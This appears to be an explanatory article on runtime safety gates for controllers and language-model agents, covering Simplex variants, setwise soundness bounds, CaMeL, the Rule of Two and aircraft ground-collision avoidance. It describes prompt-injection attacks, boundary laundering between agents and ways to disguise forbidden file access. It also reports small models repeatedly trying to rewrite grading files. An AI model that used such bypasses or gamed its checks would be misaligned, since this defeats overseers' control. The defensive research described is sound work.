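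According to Sha, engineers who use Simplex still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the gate or the fallback, that the simple components run on time, and that they work despite all the faults the designers planned for. Later authors found problems with timing and unplanned faults. Adhikary and Dey (2026) complain in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing the fallback do not set a real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so the original design may no longer work. If the rover's brakes lose half their force, it needs 20 metres to stop, and a gate that still assumes 10 will pass commands that end in a crash.

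### Returning control to the model

Phan and colleagues say that in traditional Simplex, the fallback stays in control permanently once it has taken over. A rover that had braked for an obstacle would stay there until someone retrieved it. Their version, Neural Simplex, adds a rule for returning control to the model. The gate does so if a simulation of the next several steps shows no new need for the fallback, or if the machine is far enough inside the recoverable region. Because the gate keeps checking every command afterwards, engineers can choose this rule for convenience, as long as it never returns control when the gate would immediately have to take it back.

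Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not execute them. A one-step simulation shows the effect each command would have had, and training penalises those that would have made recovery impossible.

Phan and colleagues compared this with a method that replaces each bad command with the fallback's command and trains the network on the replacement. On a simulated pole-balancing task, they trained networks with two learning algorithms for a million time steps each and tested each network from 1,000 random starting positions. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every test run, while those trained with penalties never did. This was one small task, but it suggests that how engineers train a model behind a gate can greatly affect how often the gate has to intervene.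 The safety guarantee is the same for both kinds of network, and it still holds if a network is retrained during a mission.

Neural Simplex still needs a verified fallback and a verified gate. It also assumes that the system can observe the full state of the machine, which for the rover means its exact speed and its distance from every obstacle.

### Doing without a verified fallback

For a complicated machine, verifying the fallback can be almost as hard as verifying the main controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by having the gate store a plan that it has already checked. Each step works like this:

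1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup planner extends the command into a complete plan. The plan must end in a state where the machine can safely stay forever, such as a car parked at the roadside or aircraft flying in circles that do not cross.
3. The gate simulates the plan. If the plan is safe from start to finish, the gate stores it in place of the old one.
4. If the plan is unsafe or missing, or the check takes too long, the gate keeps what remains of the old plan.
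5. The machine executes the first command of the stored plan.

The proof is again by induction. If the stored plan is safe now, its remainder will be safe at the next step, and the gate replaces it only with another safe plan. The guarantee therefore holds even if the main controller and the backup planner are both wrong every time. The trusted base consists of the gate, the model of the machine's physics it uses in its simulations, and the first plan, which engineers have to supply. The gate has to do more work than in traditional Simplex, and do it while the machine is running.

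This proof would still hold if the gate rejected every new plan, but the machine would never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about what they call transparency. The machine always executes the main controller's command if that controller proposes only recoverable commands, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan.

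They tested the design in simulations of F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. For the backup planner they used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which researchers had mostly analysed for encounters between two aircraft. On their own, the networks let two of three aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. The gate required a separation of 1,500 feet, and with it the smallest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

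Adding the gate can let aircraft fly closer together. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas the gated system let them come within 1,600 feet because that allowed them to fly straighter. A system like this will use up any distance beyond what the condition requires, so the condition has to include all the margin the engineers want. Half a foot to spare is enough in a simulation where the gate receives every aircraft's exact position. In a separate study with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for errors in sensing or movement by having the gate compute every position the robots might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

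### Why testing each proposal separately fails

These designs examine one proposal per decision. But a language model can try again after a refusal, and many systems generate several candidates and use the first or best one that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) shows that a common kind of gate loses its guarantee when this happens. The paper is a draft preprint with proofs but no experiments. It uses "generator" for any untrusted source of proposals, such as a language model, a trained controller or a planning program.

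Suppose a gate can't measure exactly whether an action is safe, so it runs a statistical test on each proposal. The test has a 5% chance of admitting an unsafe action. Suppose also that every action the model could propose at the moment is unsafe, and that the errors in the tests are independent. The chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95^k:

| Proposals | Chance that an unsafe one gets through |
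|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.92 |

This can happen even if the model is not hostile, as long as it keeps proposing different actions until the gate accepts one. The same problem arises in research, where a scientist who tests fifty useless drugs at the 5% level will very probably find one that seems to work.

The chance of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. If one faulty reading makes all the tests wrong together, retrying makes no difference and the chance stays at 0.05. If the errors never coincide, the probabilities add up to 0.5 after ten proposals and 1 after twenty. A developer who knows only that the test is wrong 5% of the time can't tell which case applies.

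One remedy is to limit the number of tries and make the test stricter. With at most ten tries and an error rate of 0.5% for each, the total chance of an error cannot exceed 5%. This works if the gate can count the tries. But a model that can calculate which actions the gate would admit may choose one before it submits anything.

### Setwise soundness

Wan and colleagues consider the set of all actions that the gate would admit at a given moment. The gate is setwise sound if this set contains no unsafe action. An action is safe if it keeps the machine within its conditions and leaves the fallback able to take over, a definition close to the one in Simplex. The probability that needs to be controlled is the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. Retrying does not increase this probability, because every retry draws on the same set.

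The invoice gate is easy to analyse this way because engineers can reason about all the payments it allows by reading two rules.

A gate that relies on sensors has to allow for their errors. Wan and colleagues recommend that it calculate a range of possible states that very probably includes the true one, then admit only actions that are safe in all of them. If the rover's sensors place the obstacle between 10.2 and 11 metres away, the rover must be able to stop within 10.2 metres. Whether the range includes the true state is then the only thing left to chance, since the rest is ordinary calculation. The range has to be right for all measurements at once. If thirteen measurements have independent errors and each has its own 95% range, the chance that all thirteen ranges are right is only 51%. A wide range also makes the gate refuse some actions that would have been safe. Wan and colleagues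 prove that no gate can entirely avoid this at runtime.

The guarantee needs two more assumptions. One is no bypass, meaning the machine executes only proposals from the admitted set and otherwise uses the fallback. If the model can reach the machine directly with probability p, the chance of harm is at least p times the rate at which the model would choose harmful actions, and nothing limits that rate.

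The assumption also rules out a gate that skips its check whenever the model reports high confidence. A bad model could always report high confidence and so bypass the check, even though every proposal still goes through the gate. The model's suggestions may remove actions from the admitted set, but they must not add any that the gate has not checked.

The other assumption is a design-time certificate, a proof completed before the system runs. It shows that the conditions will hold as long as the system executes only safe proposals and switches to the fallback only after a series of sound decisions. The fallback has this restriction because engineers verified it only for the states that sound decisions lead to. Wan and colleagues write η (eta) for the remaining risk in the certificate, such as the chance that the road is too slippery for the assumed braking distance. The value of η has to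 hold for every possible model.

### What the theorem proves

The first half of the main theorem is about a single decision. The highest probability with which any possible generator can get an unsafe proposal executed is exactly the probability that the admitted set contains an unsafe action.

In the worst case, the chance that the system executes an unsafe proposal equals the chance that the admitted set is unsound, meaning that it contains an unsafe proposal. The chance cannot be higher, because the system executes only proposals from the set. It reaches that level when the generator knows the true state of the machine and the full admitted set, and picks an unsafe proposal whenever the set contains one. No real model has that much information, but Wan and colleagues allow it so that the result also covers every weaker generator, including one that retries, one that developers have just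 retrained and one that an attacker has taken over.

The second half of the theorem is about a whole run of T decisions. Suppose that the certificate is valid and that all T sets are sound. Then at every step the system either executes a safe action or uses the fallback in circumstances that the certificate covers, so it never breaks a condition. For a violation to occur, either the certificate must fail or at least one set must contain an unsafe action. The probability that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so:

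P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α₁ is an upper limit on the probability that the first set is unsound, and so on for each decision.

For a single decision, setwise soundness at a given level is necessary for a limit on unsafe proposals at that level to hold for every generator, and it is also sufficient if there is no bypass. For the whole run, setwise soundness, no bypass and the certificate together guarantee the limit on violations, but a system without them might still be safe. For example, if the rover holds its speed with a dog 10.5 metres ahead, it has taken an unsafe action in the theorem's sense, but it hits nothing if the dog runs away. Wan and colleagues therefore never describe setwise soundness as necessary for safety. A developer whose gate lacks it needs some other argument, which will probably have to rely on the model.

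### The bound in numbers

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of an unsound set, and the certificate has a one-in-10,000 risk. The decisions add at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 to the chance of a violation, and the certificate adds 0.0001, so the total is at most 0.0011, or about 1 in 900.

The bound grows with the number of decisions. At the same risk per decision, the invoice company's 100,000 payments a year would give a bound of just over 0.1, and a million decisions would give a bound above 1, which is too high to be informative. Wan and colleagues offer an alternative for long runs. The bound becomes Γ + η if the gate's own calculation involves no randomness and engineers can show that the range of possible states will include the true one throughout the run, except with total probability Γ (gamma). Traditional Simplex is the special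 case in which the gate measures the state perfectly, so the bound is just η.

The figure of 0.0011 excludes the risk that the gate's code doesn't do what the engineers specified. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of such a programming error, as in Littlewood and Rushby's example, the engineers have to add 0.01 once for the whole run, which raises the total to 0.0111. The added risk is about nine times as large as the rest of the bound.

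The formula has no term for the model. Each α and η must hold for every history that any generator could produce, so replacing the model halfway through a run, even with a hostile one, doesn't change the bound. Wan and colleagues conclude that developers can retrain or replace the model without a new safety argument, provided that they leave the state estimate, the admission calculation and the fallback untouched. Developers should still track the number of decisions, because the bound covers only a fixed number. A new model that acts ten times as fast will use up a year's allowance of risk in about five weeks.

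The model still determines how often the gate refuses and how much work gets done. If the invoice agent proposed an unlisted payee for half of its 400 daily invoices, no thief would be paid, but the clerk would have 200 invoices a day to deal with. The model also chooses among the actions the gate admits. According to Wan and colleagues, this choice affects only performance, but "performance" then has to include every harm the conditions do not cover, such as paying a supplier twice.

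The theorem also assumes a single gate on a single path to the outside world. Wan and colleagues say that engineers would have to redo the risk accounting for several gates on separate channels. Their proof therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that can send e-mail, run code and make payments, with a separate gate for each.

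## How are such conditions enforced on language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that send an e-mail, delete a file or make a payment. Each call consists of the tool's name and some arguments, such as an account number and an amount. The gate receives each call before the tool does.

The gate can therefore block a payment to an unlisted account, the deletion of a file outside a certain folder, or a connection to an unknown internet address, but it can't block bad advice. If the agent sends the finance director a message saying that a new supplier is reliable, no field in the message shows whether the claim is true. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, call a property "boundary-enforceable" if a program can decide it from the action, its arguments and the state of the system, without interpreting the model's words.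 Truthfulness and deception don't qualify, but data theft, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring systems do, because each requires some action on the outside world.

Both kinds of harm can occur in one payment. The invoice agent can't pay $50,000 without a manager's signature, but it can persuade the manager to sign by writing a misleading note. The signature is genuine, so the gate accepts a payment that the manager would have refused after reading an accurate note.

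### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

Wan and colleagues' proof covers one gate on one path, but an agent may have ten tools. Developers usually run agents inside a framework, conventional software that reads the model's output and calls the tools. If every action already goes through that one program, engineers can make it the gate, instead of building one for each tool, and try to prove that it enforces the conditions. Moon and Varshney do this in five steps.

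1. They define a type that lists every kind of action the agent may take, with its arguments. For the invoice agent this might be `ReadInvoice(number)` and `Pay(account, amount, invoice, signature)`.
2. They replace the model with a procedure that has no body. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, must then assume that the procedure could return any value of the action type at any moment. Specialists call this "havoc".
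3. They write an abstract policy. It consists of a much simplified version of the system and a rule about each step, which may refer to the state before, the action, the resulting event and the state after. A refused action produces an event with no effect.
4. They prove that the simplified system obeys the rule for every possible sequence of actions.
5. They prove that the real program refines the simplified one. The two start in matching states, and whenever the real program takes a step, the simplified one can take a matching step with the same action. If the simplified step obeys the abstract rule, the real step must obey the corresponding rule for the real program.

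The soundness theorem follows by induction. For any sequence of actions that any model might produce, the simplified system has a matching run with the same actions, by step 5. That run obeys the rule, by step 4, so the real run does too. Unlike Wan and colleagues' bound, the theorem includes no probability of error, because the program reads exact values instead of estimating them from sensors. In their terms, the actions the program carries out are setwise sound at every step.

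The theorem is about modelled events, and it applies to the real world only under an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Every external effect available to the agent must pass through the action interface (no bypass), and the model of the system must represent it as an event. The second requirement is easier to overlook. If the payment tool also e-mails a receipt to the supplier, and the engineers modelled only the payment, the proof does not cover what the agent can put in the receipt.

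The trusted base, as Moon and Varshney list it, contains:

- the policy for the real program;
- the definitions that match its states and events to those of the simplified system;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the model's raw output into a typed action;
- Dafny's proof checker, and the compiler that translates the verified program into Python.

Moon and Varshney place the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware outside the theorem, and recommend a sandbox to limit the damage from faults in them. A company that makes a safety claim about real payments has to add all three to its trusted base. Their example of such a fault is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let attackers gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

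### What Moon and Varshney verified

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework in which developers describe an agent as a graph. Each node does one job and returns an action that determines which node runs next. They verified the loop that moves from node to node, for an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads only files in its workspace folder, calls only tools on a list, and takes no more than a set number of steps.

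These properties are modest. The second covers only which tool the agent calls, so if a payment tool is on the list, the proof allows any payment. The method can handle rules about accounts and amounts, but somebody has to write them. For the first property, the published proof requires each file path to start with the workspace's path. If that check only compares text, and no other code resolves the path first, the agent could give a path that starts in the workspace but uses ".." to leave it, and the proof would still be correct.

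Writing such proofs by hand takes specialists a long time, so Moon and Varshney had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, write the specification and the proof. Dafny checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the models to get it right. But Dafny doesn't check whether the policy is worth proving, and a model given the program might write a policy that merely describes what the program does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the program from the model while it wrote the safety property, and gave it only the interface and a template.

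Each specification also went through three checks before the final proof. First, it had to parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Next, a version with most of the proof emptied out had to fail. Finally, a version in which a language model had inserted a plausible mistake had to fail too. A specification that still passes after either change is too weak.

Moon and Varshney made four runs on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every specification passed the screening, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the units of text that language models process). Given both permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled Python program recorded only permitted ones.

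One of the proofs gave no protection. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. The model without access to the program treated each document as a tool call, which was clumsy but preserved the rule. In the comparison run, the model had access to the program and detected the mismatch. It left the list of tool calls empty and wrote nothing about documents, so the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was true only because there were no tool calls. This vacuous condition passed all three screening tests. Moon and Varshney conclude that they need a further test to check that each rule applies to at least one case that can actually occur.

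The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run this command", the gate's guarantee that the agent takes only permitted actions rules out very little.

### The invoice conditions as rules

For the invoice agent, the three conditions might look like this:

```
on Pay(account, amount_usd, invoice, signature):
    refuse if account is not in PAYEES
    refuse if amount_usd > 10000
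        and signature does not match (account, amount_usd, invoice)
        or has been used before
    otherwise send the payment to the bank

BANK_CREDENTIAL         only the gate can read it
PAYEES, SIGNING_KEYS    the agent cannot write to them
NETWORK                 the agent can reach the gate, not the bank
```

The first two conditions became tests, and the third became settings on other machines. A working version needs more detail than the sentences gave. The signature has to cover the account, the amount and the invoice number, and the gate has to accept it only once. Otherwise the agent could reuse the signature from last month's $12,000 payment on a new payment. The amount also needs a currency, since $9,000 is under the limit but £9,000 is not. The bank's own login check can't replace these tests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security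 teams, explains that a valid credential gives access to a system but doesn't determine which actions its holder may take.

Suppose a thief sends an e-mail in a supplier's name, with a $9,800 invoice and a new account number. The agent treats the e-mail as genuine and proposes the payment. The account is not in `PAYEES`, so the gate blocks the payment.

Suppose a real supplier on the list sends a $9,800 invoice for chairs that it never delivered. The account is in `PAYEES` and the amount is below the limit, so the gate allows the payment. The company could prevent this by adding a rule that compares each invoice with the warehouse's delivery records. A gate can't verify delivery from an invoice alone, but it can check a record that the agent can't edit.

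### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

The thief's e-mail could do more than ask for money. It might contain a hidden instruction to forward the company's correspondence, and the agent might obey. This attack is called prompt injection, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as an unsolved weakness of all language models. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, deals with it by keeping outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its workings. If an employee asks the agent to pay today's invoice from a furniture supplier, the system proceeds as follows:

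1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account, pay.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the text of the invoice in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. To extract the amount, the program calls a second, quarantined model. This model reads the invoice, but it has no tools and can only return a value.
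4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The first three steps fix in advance what the agent can do. A hidden instruction in the invoice can't add "forward the mail" to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the invoice. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return a false value. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who alters a recipient's address. The labels and policies are meant to catch such false values.

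The policies are the only protection that works regardless of what the model does. Separating the two models protects against outsiders, but it depends on the privileged model behaving well. If that model tried to steal, it could write the theft into its program, and only a policy could stop it.

Good policies are hard to write. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would not work for the invoice company, because outsiders write all its invoices and the gate would block every payment. The company could apply the rule only to the recipient, or take the amount from its own purchase order.

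CaMeL checks each call only when the agent makes it, so it can block a call after much of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security agent that analyses an alert at length, then tries to disconnect a computer without the required approval. The policy blocks this, but only after the agent has done all the other work. Their extension checks the plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all its possible paths, and a model checker searches the diagram exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. Some rules still can't be checked until the program runs, because they depend on actual values, such as the amount on an invoice.

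### What CaMeL costs

In independent reruns of standard tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents completed fewer tasks with it. The usual test is AgentDojo, which combines 97 ordinary tasks involving e-mail, banking, chat and travel with planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.

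The policies account for some of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks switched on. This matters for a safety case because the policies are the part that does not rely on the planner.

Separating the models lowers agents' success rate even without policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks with five language models and no policies. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. For example, an ordinary agent that opens an invoice and finds a reference to a credit note can fetch the note,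 but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provided for that case.

### Where the protection leaks

Garby and colleagues found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. In a simplified version of their first example, a program starts by marking a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never runs the removal step, so the interpreter never labels the mark as secret. The program can then e-mail an outsider if the mark is present, which reveals that the balance is high.

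The second gap involves retries, which also defeated the statistical gates in Wan and colleagues' analysis. When a policy blocks a program, the block itself can reveal one bit of a secret. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part that tracks information, so an attacker can repeat this until they have extracted the whole secret. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used a proof checker to prove its tracking rules sound. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and 2 of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

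There is a larger gap when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to e-mail the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the records and the second summarised them, and neither was misled. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which sent messages. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as instructions from its user and added the e-mail to its program.

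Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any such team is open to it if even one tool returns untrusted data, provided that the agents are flexible enough to pass results on to each other. Their remedy gives each request two parts, an instruction that the receiving model reads and a set of variables that it doesn't. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They then tested all three arrangements on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attacks for each model:

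| Language model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate instructions and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the last row as evidence that the newest models no longer need the protection. The attacks in the test are fixed, and in a large competition, people who adapted their attacks got past every frontier model included. The remedy lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by only about 3 further percentage points. It also has the first of Garby and colleagues' gaps, because it uses the same interpreter.

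Untrusted data can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes, which is a serious problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an attacker disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and an agent with a sound plan for dismissing cookie notices clicked on the advertisement. Checking the page's underlying code caught some versions of this attack and missed others. A second attack, which altered pixels on the screen, got past even the strictest combination of checks.

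### The Agents Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a special interpreter, and few developers will build one. Meta offers a condition that they can remember. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

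To steal private data by prompt injection, an attacker needs all three, because the attack has to get an instruction to the agent, reach the data and send the data out. If a task requires all three, Meta says that the agent should not work autonomously and that a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' invoices, draws on the company's account and makes payments. It can still comply if property C is restricted. In Meta's example, an e-mail assistant satisfies the rule by sending messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. The invoice company's payee list restricts property C in much the same way. But the rule does not define a trusted recipient or a sensitive system, so the developer has to define them before a machine can check compliance.

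Meta acknowledges that the rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person who is supposed to approve each action may click "confirm" without reading. Some agents run in the background, where asking a person is impractical. Meta hopes to have other AI models supervise these agents, but the safety case would then have to rely on those models. The rule is also designed only for dangers that come from outside the agent. An agent that reads only trusted documents but has full access to production systems satisfies the rule, yet it could do great damage if its own aims were bad.

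### Letting the agent learn without widening its permissions

Agents increasingly learn while in use by saving notes and writing new tools for themselves, and developers also update the underlying model. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) separates what an agent learns from what it may do. The operator writes down the agent's task, its prohibitions and the most authority it can ever have, and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of that document. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint when the agent starts to check whether the document has changed. The document doesn't include the agent's memory, skills or model, which can change freely. The agent may tighten its own limits, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and produces a new fingerprint.

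At the invoice company, the agent might learn that one supplier's bills are always correct. That could affect which payments it proposes, but the finance director would still have to sign a new document to raise the $10,000 limit.

Qin and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent ever exceeds its authority during a run is at most δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash. The first term is the chance that the gate misjudges the effect of some action. The second is the chance of a bypass or programming fault, and the third is the chance of a forged fingerprint or signature. As in Wan and colleagues' bound, no term depends on the model or on what it has learned. The proof assumes that the learning parts of the agent can't write to the document, the signatures or the gate.

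The gate checks an action's effect, not its name, and it also has to check actions in combination. Reading a password and sending data over the network may each be harmless, but doing one after the other could send the password to a thief. The invoice conditions have a similar weakness. Two payments of $9,000 to one supplier both pass, although together they settle an $18,000 bill that should have needed a signature. To catch this, the gate would have to add up recent payments to each supplier.

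To estimate the first term, Qin and colleagues attacked their own gate. They chose four forbidden effects, such as reading a secret file or rewriting the file that grades the agent's work, and disguised each in eight ways, for a total of 32 attempts. They then compared four versions of the gate:

| What the gate examines | Share of forbidden actions it allowed |
|---|---|
| The action's name and stated purpose | 0.75 |
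| Forbidden text within the action | 0.50 |
| The file that the named path really leads to | 0.25 |
| The file that the program actually opens as it runs | 0.00 |

The third version missed two ways of disguising access to a forbidden file. In one, the agent writes a harmless temporary file and then renames it over the forbidden one. In the other, a helper program chooses the file only at run time. The fourth version catches both because it monitors each file as the file is opened.

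The 0.00 is a good result for these attacks, but it does not show that the first term is zero. Each of the eight disguises worked equally well for all four effects, so the 32 attacks represent only eight different ideas, and an attacker could think of others. The monitor also watches only the agent's own process, and Qin and colleagues say it would need an extension to follow other programs the agent starts.

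In one experiment, two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, had to repair faulty programs while the system kept reporting that their work was still failing. Without a gate, each model tried to rewrite the grading file in all 12 runs of its hardest task. With the gate on, no such edit went through. On one task that Qwen could solve honestly, it did so in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. In a separate test of decisions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never chose a forbidden shortcut, so the high rates for the small models are weak evidence about current ones.

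Qin and colleagues measured this on actions that affect files, which can be monitored. For arbitrary commands and programs, they concede that no gate can always determine the effect in advance, because the general problem is undecidable. The invoice company can avoid this by giving its agent a payment form and no command line.

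## How does this work for vehicles and aircraft, where the gate must perceive the world?

The invoice gate gets every fact it needs from a form, a list and a signature. The gate on a vehicle has to work out from sensors where the vehicle is and what it might hit, and the sensors can be wrong. The problem is easiest when the obstacle is the ground, which stays still and which engineers can map in advance, and fighter aircraft already carry a gate for that case.

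### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It follows the Simplex pattern, with the pilot as the unverified controller.

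*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of Auto GCAS, which keeps projecting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. If that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system takes over. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity), and hands back control once the aircraft will clear the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported after a series of flight tests that the system combines satellite positioning with a stored digital terrain map.

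The F-16 makes the same recovery manoeuvre every time, so engineers can verify it in advance. The manoeuvre also needs little computing power in flight, and pilots trust it because it matches their own training.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

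The designers also had to decide how long the system should wait before taking over. They measured this as "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to settle on 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available does not count as a nuisance.

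The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third in their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when any part the system depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit might otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off, so false alarms are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. The off switch is a tolerable bypass because the pilot also wants to avoid the ground, but if an AI model were flying, engineers would have to make sure the model could not use it.

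The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Each save depends on someone's judgment that the aircraft would have crashed. Popular Science describes two unconscious pilots who regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, and the Air Force Safety Center counted both as saves. A count of saves also omits any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't provide a failure rate. Still, the US Navy is confident enough to begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

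The safety claim depends on the navigation system, the terrain map and the prediction of how the aircraft will respond, none of which has to recognise anything. A terrain map doesn't show other aircraft, so avoiding them requires another system. The military version chooses among nine manoeuvres. Airliners carry a related system, which *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes as the most common of its kind.

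Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its gate uses no AI, either to perceive or to act. Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace, and a conventional navigation system can check that it does. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible. Putting a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track instead of a shared road, for example, removes the need to recognise pedestrians.

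### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car on an ordinary road has to deal with moving obstacles that no map shows. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of conditions for this case, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. In plain words, its five rules are to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, not to cut in recklessly, to give way even to someone who should have given way to you, to be careful where the view is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. The name reflects the aim that a car following the rules should never be responsible for a collision, although another car may still run into it.

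The first rule has an exact form. The gap to the car ahead must be at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols are:

- d, the smallest safe gap
- v_r, the speed of the car behind, which is the one that has to obey the rule
- v_f, the speed of the car in front
- ρ (rho), the time the rear car takes to respond
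- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least that the rear car will brake once it has responded
- b_max, the most that the front car might brake

In the bad case that the formula describes, the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes only moderately, and the two must not touch. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car starts braking at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s².

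1. During the response, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
2. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres.
3. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
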